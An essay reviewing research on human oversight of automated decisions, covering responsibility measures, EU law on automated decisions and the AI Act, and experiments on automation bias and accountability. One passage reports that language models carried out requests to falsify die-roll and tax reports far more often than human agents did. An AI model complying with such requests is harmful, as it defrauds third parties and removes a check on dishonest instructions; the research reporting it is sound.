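### How much of the decision is the person's?

Green and Elish rely on cases to show that operators have little influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to calculate how much. When a machine gives a two-way classification and a person then chooses between two actions, their measure is

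Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where X is the person's action and Y is the machine's classification. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the machine recommended. If the person always follows the machine, nothing remains and their share is 0%. If the recommendation makes no difference to what they do, their share is 100%.

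Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, applied this to a simulated factory. An inspector saw rectangles of varying height and had to discard defective items, which tended to be taller and made up 40% of the total. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified each item. The accurate machine flagged 87% of the defective items and 13% of the good ones. The weaker machine flagged 69% and 31%, and was about as good as an inspector working alone. The inspector lost two points for missing a defective item and one for discarding a good one.

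The table shows what these settings imply for an inspector who uses all the information perfectly.

| | Accurate machine | Weaker machine |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged items the inspector discards | 98% | 79% |
| Unflagged items the inspector discards | 1% | 16% |
| Uncertainty about the inspector's action, H(X) | 0.98 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Uncertainty left after seeing the light, H(X\|Y) | 0.12 bits | 0.68 bits |
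| Inspector's share of responsibility | 12% | 69% |

When the machine is accurate, even an ideal inspector with complete authority to overrule the machine almost always follows the light, because their own view of the rectangle is rarely good enough to outweigh it. In the earlier paper's weapon system example, the human share fell below 20% once the machine's sensitivity was more than double the person's.

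Sixty engineering students then did the task in pairs, one inspecting and the other observing. The inspectors behaved much as the model predicted, and both groups gave broadly similar ratings of how much the inspector contributed. But inspectors tended to attribute bad outcomes to the machine more than to their own limitations, while observers judging those outcomes made too little allowance for how good the machine was. Douer and Meyer conclude that people working with a system far better than they are may be right to feel that they contribute little, and that managers may blame them for errors when they were right to trust the system. They had found a similar pattern in a real factory, where managers considered control room operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified.

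This complicates the idea of a moral buffer, because a person who says "the machine decided" may be describing their influence accurately rather than making an excuse. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) found that people felt more responsible when the model assigned them a larger share of responsibility. About half of that effect came through how they actually behaved. If felt responsibility follows real influence, telling people that a decision is theirs may not persuade them when they can see that they have little influence over it.

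However, the measure does little to show whether a person's contribution is any good. An inspector who ignored the light and tossed a coin would score 100%. Suppose, by contrast, that software recommends "yes" and "no" equally often and is wrong 1% of the time in each direction. A reviewer who corrected every error and changed nothing else would score only 8%, although everyone with a wrong recommendation would get the right decision because of that reviewer. Douer and Meyer designed the measure to help engineers estimate a person's average influence before they build a system. It is much less suitable for deciding who was to blame in a particular case.

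Douer and Meyer conclude from low shares of responsibility that people contribute most when they have information the machine lacks, or are better at choosing how to act on it. An inspector who could pick up an item and shake it would have more influence than one who saw only a rectangle, and probably more reason to pay attention.

### What European law requires

Two European Union laws deal directly with people who oversee automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest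 the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

Article 22 doesn't describe what the human must know or be able to do. Green argues that an organisation could escape the restriction by having someone approve each decision without reading it, and that the right to ask for a human helps only people who know about it and have already suffered the decision. European and British guidance tries to prevent approval without reading by warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision may count as solely automated. But, as with VioGén's acceptance rate, frequent agreement doesn't show that nobody examined the cases. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily.

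The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much more specific about systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Provision | What it requires | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) and (2) | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Provider |
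| Article 14(3) | Suitable oversight measures, including any that the deployer is to carry out | Mainly the provider |
| Article 14(4) | Overseers who are able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Provider, by making this possible |
| Article 26(2) | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer |

Article 14(4) also names automation bias, and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware that they may trust the system too readily. Awareness may not be enough if, as Green reports, the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

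On paper, the Act follows the principle that responsibility should come with control. Sterz and colleagues find their conditions of power and knowledge in most of its provisions. These provisions require organisations to put a capable person in a position to catch errors, and the Act's fines are for organisations that fail to do so. They don't make an individual employee legally responsible for catching every error, though a self-employed professional could be both deployer and overseer. The overseer may still be accountable for a careless decision under an employment contract, a professional code or the law of negligence.

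The wording leaves a lot open. The measures in Article 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may not need all of them for every system. Sterz and colleagues also note that the wording mentions understanding the system's output but not its input, so an officer could know exactly what "low risk" meant without knowing that the questionnaire had left out a threat. If the Act covered a system like VioGén, a court might also have to decide whether an override that works in only one direction is enough.

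Under the Act as adopted, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as policing and recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The dates and text in force may have changed since, so they are worth checking when deciding whether a particular system is covered.

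### Somebody has to answer

A serious objection to this argument is that almost everyone in a large organisation can truthfully say they had limited control. The programmer followed a specification, the manager relied on the programmer, and the reviewer relied on the software. If responsibility requires full control, nobody will be responsible, and the family of someone who died will have no one to question. Organisations would also have an incentive to divide up the work so that no employee had enough control to be blamed.

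Blaming the machine doesn't solve this. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes the philosopher John Danaher's argument that a robot can cause harm but is not a proper target of blame, because it lacks beliefs, intentions and moral understanding. It also describes Sven Nyholm's view that people remain in charge of an automated car even when it does most of the work, because they set its goals, supervise it and manage it, and so they should answer for it. Elish also accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

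American aviation regulations have long made a named person, the pilot in command, "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. Elish objects that control has shifted to the autopilot while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. But the rule does give the pilot authority along with the responsibility, whereas a welfare clerk who has to sign automated decisions may have no comparable right to refuse.

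Someone needs to answer for an accident, but it doesn't follow that the person nearest to it should. Nyholm's reasons apply at least as well to a police chief who chooses a facial recognition system and decides how officers may use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to divide oversight among several people. In a hospital, a radiologist could correct an AI system's report on one patient, a system designer could watch for a decline in accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer could order the hospital to have the system retrained. Each would have a defined task and the means to do it.

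Under that arrangement, Detroit's chief would have to explain why the department used a tool that was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective would have to explain the arrest, with neither explanation excusing the other person. But the chief can't read every case file, so the department would still depend on detectives to look for evidence beyond the match. Giving them the power to do so doesn't guarantee that they will.

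## Whether sharing a decision with a machine reduces responsibility and checking

The distancing argument claims that people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine, and that people who feel less responsible check less. A machine could reduce checking even if both claims were false. A driver whose new car has a warning light for low tyre pressure may stop looking at the tyres because they expect the light to come on if something is wrong, but still feel entirely responsible for the car. To test the argument, an experiment has to measure felt responsibility as well as errors, and few measure both.

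### How an automated aid changes what people notice

The clearest evidence that automation reduces checking comes from the simulated flying task in Skitka's NASA report. For just over an hour, 80 undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button for each of 100 events, such as a gauge going into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six, and recommended the wrong response to another six.

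| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce it | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Recommended the wrong response | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Judging by the totals, the unaided group also got nearly all of the last six events right. The aid prevented about 11 errors and caused about 6, so people did better overall with it despite checking less.

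The participants don't seem to have overrated the aid. They guessed afterwards that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. It also didn't free up their attention for the joystick, since their tracking was no better and they reported trying just as hard. They may have felt that they could leave the gauges to the aid. But they may also have got into the habit of waiting for an announcement. After an aid has correctly announced dozens of events, its silence is a fairly good sign that nothing is wrong.

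Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the display and worked on multiplication problems. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

Pairs did no better than people working alone on either type of error. Across the whole study, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. If two people each missed an average of 1.85 events independently, both would miss the same event only about 0.6 times. Pairs missed far more than that, which fits social loafing. But the co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic, and Skitka reports no ratings of how responsible the crews felt.

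The same study compared three kinds of training. One group was told they *could* verify the aid's recommendations against the gauges and map, and a second was told they *must*. A third was told they must and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 wrong recommendations on average, compared with 3.31 for the second and 3.84 for the first. The difference between the first and second groups was too small to rule out chance. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation made no difference, and nothing reduced omission errors.

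An order to verify assigns responsibility for checking about as clearly as an employer can, but explaining the errors worked better. This suggests that some participants followed bad recommendations because they didn't realise how easily people do this, rather than because they thought checking was somebody else's job.

### Whether people feel less responsible

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, tested whether people feel less responsible when they decide with a machine than when they decide alone. Their experiment at the University of Jena had 399 participants, mostly students. Participants chose between a selfish split of money, €12 for themselves and €2 for a stranger, and a fair one that gave both €10. Some chose alone, and others chose with another participant or a computer. When two partners chose, the selfish split went through only if both picked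 it. The computer picked it as often as people had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this.

Participants then rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100. Those who decided alone rated theirs 14 points higher than those who decided with another person. Ratings were about 2 points lower with a computer partner than with a human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together, these figures imply that people felt roughly 16 points less responsible deciding with a computer than deciding alone.

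Kirchkamp and Strobel expected people to feel more responsible when they shared a decision with a computer than with another person, because a computer has no free will and can't suffer from being blamed. These differences seem not to have mattered to participants, who felt about as responsible for the outcome with a computer as with a human partner, even though the computer ran a very simple program that only copied how often other people had been selfish.

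The lower ratings may be partly accurate. A participant who wanted the selfish split needed the partner's agreement, and so had less influence than someone deciding alone, although one who wanted the fair split could still impose it without that agreement.

Behaviour changed less than the ratings did. Selfish choices were least common among people deciding alone, more common with a computer and most common with another person, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Guilt didn't differ reliably either. With only about 61 people making choices in each version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that people who report less responsibility will act differently.

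*Don't blame me* used a task closer to overseeing a machine. Its 274 participants watched ten short videos from a self-flying delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and participants had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen listed six actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or blocked some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how far they agreed that they were responsible for it.

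Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. The AI could apparently remove four of the six options without making people feel noticeably less responsible. This fits Douer and Meyer's earlier finding that people's sense of responsibility tends to follow their real influence.

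Participants with one option also made the most accurate decisions, and made them fastest. But in the first nine videos the AI never blocked the right action, so when it left only one, that was the right one. Participants had no wrong recommendation to catch, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught one, and their accuracy doesn't show that feeling less responsible did no harm.

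The paper is inconsistent about whether people shifted responsibility onto the AI. According to its abstract, judgements about the AI and its developer did not differ between the groups. Its results section reports a significant difference for the AI between participants with one option and those with six, but doesn't make clear which group held it more responsible. This matters because Bandura's idea of displacement implies that the AI's responsibility should rise as the person's falls. If it didn't rise, participants may simply have noticed that they had no choice.

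### Teachers correcting a machine's marks

Most people who review automated decisions are free to disagree with them. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well 1,339 Greek teachers used that freedom. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10 that was randomly labelled as a colleague's or an AI's. A checklist showed which of the answer's five parts were right. In half the cases four parts were right, so the work deserved 8, and in the rest only one was right, so it deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

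The table shows the average distance between the teacher's mark and the correct one. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be 3 points out.

| | Label said a colleague | Label said an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh (should be 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Mark too lenient (should be 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label made teachers' corrections less accurate. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age and subject. Without that adjustment, the increase was 0.2 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

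The effect is real but fairly small, at about a third of a mark out of ten. Whichever label they saw, teachers left larger errors in marks that were too lenient, perhaps because they disliked taking marks away from a student. The experiment compared an AI with a colleague but had no group of teachers who marked the work from scratch, so it can't show how much people relax when *anyone* has already given an answer.

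Distancing does not easily explain why teachers treated harsh and lenient marks differently. If an AI label made teachers feel that the mark was no longer theirs, they should have let both kinds of error stand. Goulas and colleagues think that people read harshness as a sign of competence. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people don't give a lenient AI "the same benefit of the doubt". If so, the problem would be misplaced trust. A teacher could feel completely responsible for the student and still think that a strict machine's mark was probably justified.

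The task was also unusually easy, because anyone could work out the right mark by counting the ticks on the checklist. Teachers who failed to correct the AI's mark had the information they needed. In a real classroom they would have to judge the answer themselves, usually when they were tired and had many more to mark. They might then rely on the AI more, or think harder because they had no checklist.

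By contrast, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as if they were statistically independent. Giving predictions too little weight isn't scrutiny either, but the finding shows that experts don't automatically defer to a machine.

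### Whether feeling less responsible makes people check less

Researchers have mostly studied the link between responsibility and errors by asking people after a task how responsible they felt and comparing their answers with their mistakes. Skitka did this with 39 of the participants who had the automated aid in the first flying study.

| What participants reported afterwards | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors |
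|---|---|---|
| The aid let them off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| The aid helped them respond more accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Estimated share of events where the aid gave a wrong instruction | −0.35 | −0.44 |

A correlation of 0.66 is high for this kind of research. It means that differences in off-loading statistically account for about 44% of the variation in commission errors. If off-loading had caused those errors, reducing it would be a very good way to prevent them.

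But there are reasons to doubt that it did. People gave the ratings after the task and may partly have been excusing their mistakes. The wording is also ambiguous. Someone who agreed that the aid "allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events" might have meant only that they had let it watch the gauges. In that case, the correlation mostly shows that people who stopped watching the gauges missed more gauge events.

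Trust could explain the errors about as well as off-loading does, because people who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors. Trust also fits the last row, where participants who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors, presumably because they watched it more closely. (Skitka's discussion says the opposite, that the people who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the minus signs suggest that distrust went with fewer errors.) A participant who trusted the aid would probably have agreed with both statements and checked less, even if feeling less responsible had no effect of its own.

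Goulas and colleagues also asked about responsibility. They report that the AI's perceived ability and responsibility explain over half of its effect on harsh marks. Taken one at a time, ability accounts for 73% of the effect and responsibility for 47%. These add up to more than 100% because the two ratings overlap.

This is weaker support for distancing than it sounds, because the teachers rated how responsible the original grader was, not how responsible they felt themselves. A teacher might well think both were responsible. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, which is why Goulas and colleagues call the analysis "suggestive".

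The explanation also accounts for the extra deference only if teachers who saw the AI label thought the grader more able than teachers who saw the colleague label did. But Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the AI as *less* able than a colleague, for both harsh and lenient marks. Megalokonomou, interviewed in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), calls this gap between what teachers said and what they did the most surprising finding. Teachers' general opinions about AI may have little to do with how they treat a particular mark, but in that case their ratings of the AI are a poor guide to why they left that mark alone.

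Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, come closer to measuring the reviewer's own sense of responsibility. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The researchers had tampered with the data to make the AI wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw an explanation of how the car's features had affected the AI's estimate. Afterwards, everyone rated how far they held the AI, rather than themselves or anyone else, responsible for the decisions.

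On average, participants gave up one right answer because of the AI and corrected only 0.6 wrong ones, so they would have done slightly better without it. Those who gave the AI more responsibility were more likely to abandon right answers, even after allowing for how competent and transparent they thought it was. This is the best evidence in these experiments that giving responsibility to a machine goes with poorer scrutiny, because differences in trust don't fully explain the link.

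The link still doesn't show whether participants held the AI responsible before they changed their answers or only afterwards. Someone who has changed four answers to match the AI can truthfully say that it was largely responsible for them. If that fully explained the link, holding the AI responsible should also correlate with helpful changes. It does, but the simple correlation is weaker (0.19, compared with 0.32 for harmful changes), and the link with helpful changes is no longer significant after the same adjustments. Participants got no feedback on their answers, which makes it less likely that they were making excuses for mistakes they knew about.

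Matschak and colleagues worried more specifically that explanations might backfire by making the AI seem like a responsible decision-maker. Participants who found the AI transparent did give it more responsibility, but they may have been people who liked the AI in general. The researchers controlled only who saw the explanations, and seeing them had a correlation of just 0.10 with giving the AI responsibility and about the same with harmful changes. Correlations that small could easily arise by chance among 200 people. Removing explanations from software because of this result would be premature.

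### Letting a machine do the cheating

Distancing might have more effect when people already know that something is wrong, because a moral buffer is useful to someone who wants to cheat but not to a reviewer who overlooks an error.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. They could earn the most by lying that every roll was a six. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report for them, with three ways of instructing it.

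| Who reported the rolls | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, following a rule the participant wrote for each number | about 75% |
| A machine, trained on example data the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine, following a dial the participant set between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. A person who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the machine to work out how to make it.

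The dial makes people look somewhat more dishonest than the other methods do, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as dishonest, whether someone moved it one notch or asked for maximum profit. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues measured how far the reports exceeded the real rolls, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

Whether the agent is a machine seems to matter less than how vague the instructions are. In a third study, 390 people wrote ordinary instructions for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no reliable difference between those for humans and those for machines. The difference was also small in a similar game about tax, where people told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and told humans to declare 85.0%. A manager who tells a salesperson to "do whatever it takes" may be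 able to deny responsibility in much the same way as someone who sets a machine's dial.

Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions in every study but found no clear pattern. The experiments therefore show that people behave worse when they can avoid stating what they want, but not that feeling less responsible is the reason.

Machines did follow instructions to cheat more often than people. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, all now well out of date, carried out roughly 60% of them in the tax game and 95% in the die game. A human assistant who refuses to falsify a form acts as a check on the person giving the orders. Replacing the assistant with a compliant machine removes that check, however responsible the person in charge feels.

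### How strong the evidence is

There is moderate evidence that sharing a decision with a machine makes people feel less responsible. Kirchkamp and Strobel and *Don't blame me* both randomly assigned people to conditions and found a clear drop in felt responsibility. But the drop was no larger with a computer than with a human partner, and in the drone task it appeared only when people had no choice left. Both experiments used simple, low-stakes tasks, and neither followed people as they approved recommendations at work over months, where a sense of ownership might fade more gradually.

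The evidence that feeling less responsible makes people check less is weak. It consists of correlations from Skitka and from Matschak and colleagues, based on questions that people answered after they had made their mistakes. The claim could well be true, but trust and habit explain most of the same results.

Skitka's experiment is strong evidence that an automated aid can make people miss things on a simple monitoring task. The results for expert judgement are mixed. The Greek teachers deferred to AI only when it was harsh, and the radiologists gave it too little weight.

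The remedy depends on why reviewers check less. If they check less because the decision no longer feels like theirs, making them answerable for it might help. If they check less because the machine is usually right, they may already feel answerable but see no reason to look, and an employer would do better to show them examples of its mistakes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give everyone the same machine with the same track record, make only some people feel responsible for the result, and count both the errors each group catches and the good recommendations it rejects.

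## Whether accountable people catch more machine errors

In the 1990s, psychologists began testing the effects of accountability on people who use automated aids, but they have run few experiments. Wilkins (2019) reviewed the subject in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* and found only two published experiments, although at least one more existed, with airline pilots.

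The experiments also differ in what they measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's skill with AI, argues that researchers must measure both how well people catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone. Only some of the experiments below allow both measurements.

### Students in simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), who later tested a similar idea in recruitment, report in *Check the box!* that these students also checked the aid's recommendations more.

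Students who had to answer for other parts of the task did not show this benefit. That makes sense, because someone who expects questions about how steadily they held the joystick has no new reason to look at the gauges. Similarly, an insurer that holds clerks accountable for how many files they close shouldn't expect them to find more mistakes in those files.

Accountability is well suited to flying tasks like this one. In the first flying study in the NASA report, Skitka found that 23% of the students with an aid followed all six of its wrong recommendations and only one student followed none, which left a lot of room for improvement. Unlike most reviewers, the students also had gauges that were always accurate, so a more careful student would catch wrong recommendations without rejecting many good ones.

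The size of the benefit is hard to judge. Wilkins notes that in earlier experiments the researcher was present and acted as an authority figure, which may have made students more obedient as well as more accountable. But people in a laboratory usually expect someone to evaluate them, and Kupfer and colleagues note that this made it hard for Skitka's team to manipulate responsibility. If the students in the comparison group already felt somewhat accountable, the experiment may have underestimated the effect of accountability.

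Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had already studied two groups of people in a simulated cockpit and found less automation bias among those who "perceived themselves as accountable". These may not have been the people the researchers had made accountable. The same four researchers also wrote up the experiment with airline pilots, and the two studies may share some participants, so treating this one as separate confirmation would be risky.

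Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, varied the reliability of the aid as well as accountability. In a simulated combat task, 52 undergraduates identified targets with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. People with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable participants. Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability may protect people from an unreliable aid.

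Accountability may help people catch more machine errors, but the difference in errors between the two aids could also disappear if accountable people simply stopped using them. Suppose a participant working alone identifies 75 of every 100 targets correctly. If they ignore the aid, they will make 25 errors whichever aid they have. If they always follow it, they will make 40 errors with the 60% aid and 20 with the 80% aid. Ignoring the aid therefore removes the difference, but it also adds five errors for people with the better aid. Ruling this out would require checking whether accountable participants still benefited from the 80% aid. The experiment was also small, with only about 13 people for each combination of aid and accountability.

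### Airline pilots

*Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional pilots rather than students. The pilots, who were used to highly automated "glass cockpits", flew simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers reanalysed the results, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

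The evidence that assigned responsibility has no effect comes from an experiment, in which the researchers decided which pilots to make accountable. They did not control which pilots felt accountable. Those who did may have differed from the others in many ways, any of which could explain why they checked more.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 50 of 100 pilots are conscientious and check the automation 80% of the time, while the other 50 check it 40% of the time. Feeling accountable doesn't change how often either group checks. Afterwards, 40 of the conscientious pilots say they felt accountable, compared with 10 of the others.

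| What pilots said | Conscientious | Less conscientious | Average rate of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt accountable | 40 | 10 | 72% |
| Did not feel accountable | 10 | 40 | 48% |

In this example, the pilots who feel accountable check much more, but making a pilot feel more accountable would change nothing. Experience could produce the same pattern in the real study, where experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones. If the newer pilots also felt more accountable, perhaps because they had taken their flying exams more recently, then pilots who felt accountable would make fewer omission errors even if feeling accountable prevented none.

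The pilots also described their feelings after the flight, so those who had just checked everything twice could have said they felt accountable because of how they had behaved. Asking before the flight would remove this problem, but conscientious pilots might still both feel more accountable and check more carefully. The researchers also chose the comparison after the fact, which makes the result more likely to be a fluke than if they had planned it in advance.

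Felt responsibility could still help. One possible explanation for the lack of an effect from imposed accountability is that airline pilots already answer to their employer and to regulators, and risk their own lives if they miss something, so an experimenter can't add much. Kennedy's professional auditors similarly showed none of the recency bias that accountability removed in students. If this explanation is right, telling people that they are accountable should help most when they don't already feel accountable.

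To find out whether feeling responsible makes people check, researchers would have to make some randomly chosen people feel more responsible and see whether they checked more than the others.

### Students playing recruiters

Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine that they were recruiters filling two jobs. For each job, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had planted three mistakes in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it hadn't recognised the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover the mistakes only by clicking past the overview to an applicant's own pages.

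One group read only a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that it used AI, that similar systems had made errors, and that checking its assessments was therefore essential. The third group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The third group's message therefore combined assigned responsibility with accountability.

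| | Basic description | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed applicant pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed applicant pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Chatbot transcripts opened, second job | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Right applicants chosen (of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen (of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
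| Participants' rating of their own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People who read that they were responsible opened slightly more pages than those who read the basic description, but the differences could easily be due to chance. They didn't choose more of the right applicants. The warning about errors increased checking in some places, most clearly in the detailed pages for the first job and the chatbot transcripts for the second, but the warned group didn't choose significantly better applicants either.

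This experiment is the most direct evidence against the idea that an employer can improve scrutiny simply by telling people that a decision is theirs, but the evidence is fairly weak. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 8 detailed pages to 15. For the first job, the plausible effect of the responsibility message ranged from about 4 fewer pages to about 8 more, and the top of that range is larger than the increase the warning produced.

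For the same reason, the experiment did not prove that warnings work better than responsibility. The warning beat the basic description and the responsibility message did not, but those results don't compare the two messages with each other. On the first job, warned participants opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, and those told they were responsible opened 10.5. A rough calculation from the averages and the spread of the results suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The warning looks better, but a larger experiment could change that.

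Kupfer and colleagues also tested whether the responsibility message had made people feel responsible, by asking participants to rate the statement that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible "due to the GDPR". Average agreement was 3.5 out of 5 in the group that read the message and 2.6 in the group with the basic description. This suggests the message worked, but only one group's instructions had mentioned the GDPR. Someone in another group who felt deeply responsible, but hadn't been thinking about data protection law, would have had good reason to disagree with the statement. If the message did make people feel more responsible, it did so without increasing checking, which would count against the hopeful reading of the pilots' results.

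Both messages told people to verify the dashboard, but one gave the law as the reason and the other gave the machine's mistakes. This fits what Skitka found with flight crews, where an order to verify did little but an explanation of the errors helped somewhat. Participants told that the law requires a check may do just enough to comply, whereas those who expect to find a mistake have something to look for.

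Even so, the warned participants didn't always look where the mistakes were. On the second job, the clearest increase was in how much they read of the applicants' chatbot conversations, which contained answers to a personality questionnaire and none of the planted mistakes. Counting clicks would therefore have overstated how useful their extra checking was.

Across all participants, those who opened more detailed pages chose more of the right applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. As with the pilots, this doesn't prove that more checking would improve anyone's choices, because careful people might both open more pages and judge applicants better. But the results for the first job are compatible with a real benefit. If the correlation were entirely causal, the extra checking prompted by the warning should have added about 0.25 right choices per person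 on average, and the warned group made 0.29 more. The experiment was too small to distinguish that difference from luck, and it disappeared on the second job.

The task was also rather easy. On average, every group chose more than four of the five right applicants, which left little room for improvement. A recruiter with 300 applications and other work to do might benefit more from either message, or might ignore both.

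Warned participants were significantly more pleased with their decisions than those who had read the basic description (last row of the table), although their decisions were not significantly better. They had done more work and may have assumed that it had improved their decisions. By contrast, Hoffmann and colleagues found in a 2017 experiment that having to justify their judgements made people less confident but no less prone to error. A reviewer's confidence therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether accountability has helped.

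### Warning people about errors

If warnings work better than responsibility, they should also work without any mention of responsibility. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments. Participants imagined that they were clinicians and sorted made-up tissue samples into healthy and diseased by whether they contained more dark or light cells. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60–40 mix of cells. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

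The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second (198 people online) | It can be biased and make errors | about 17% | about 14% |
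| | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Third (243 people online) | It can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Same warning, but no AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest that warnings help. In the first, students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong followed fewer of the bad ones than students who read nothing about accuracy, although the difference was clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. When the AI was right, all three groups made errors on only 1% to 2% of samples, so the warning seems to have made students better at telling good recommendations from bad, not just more willing to override the AI.

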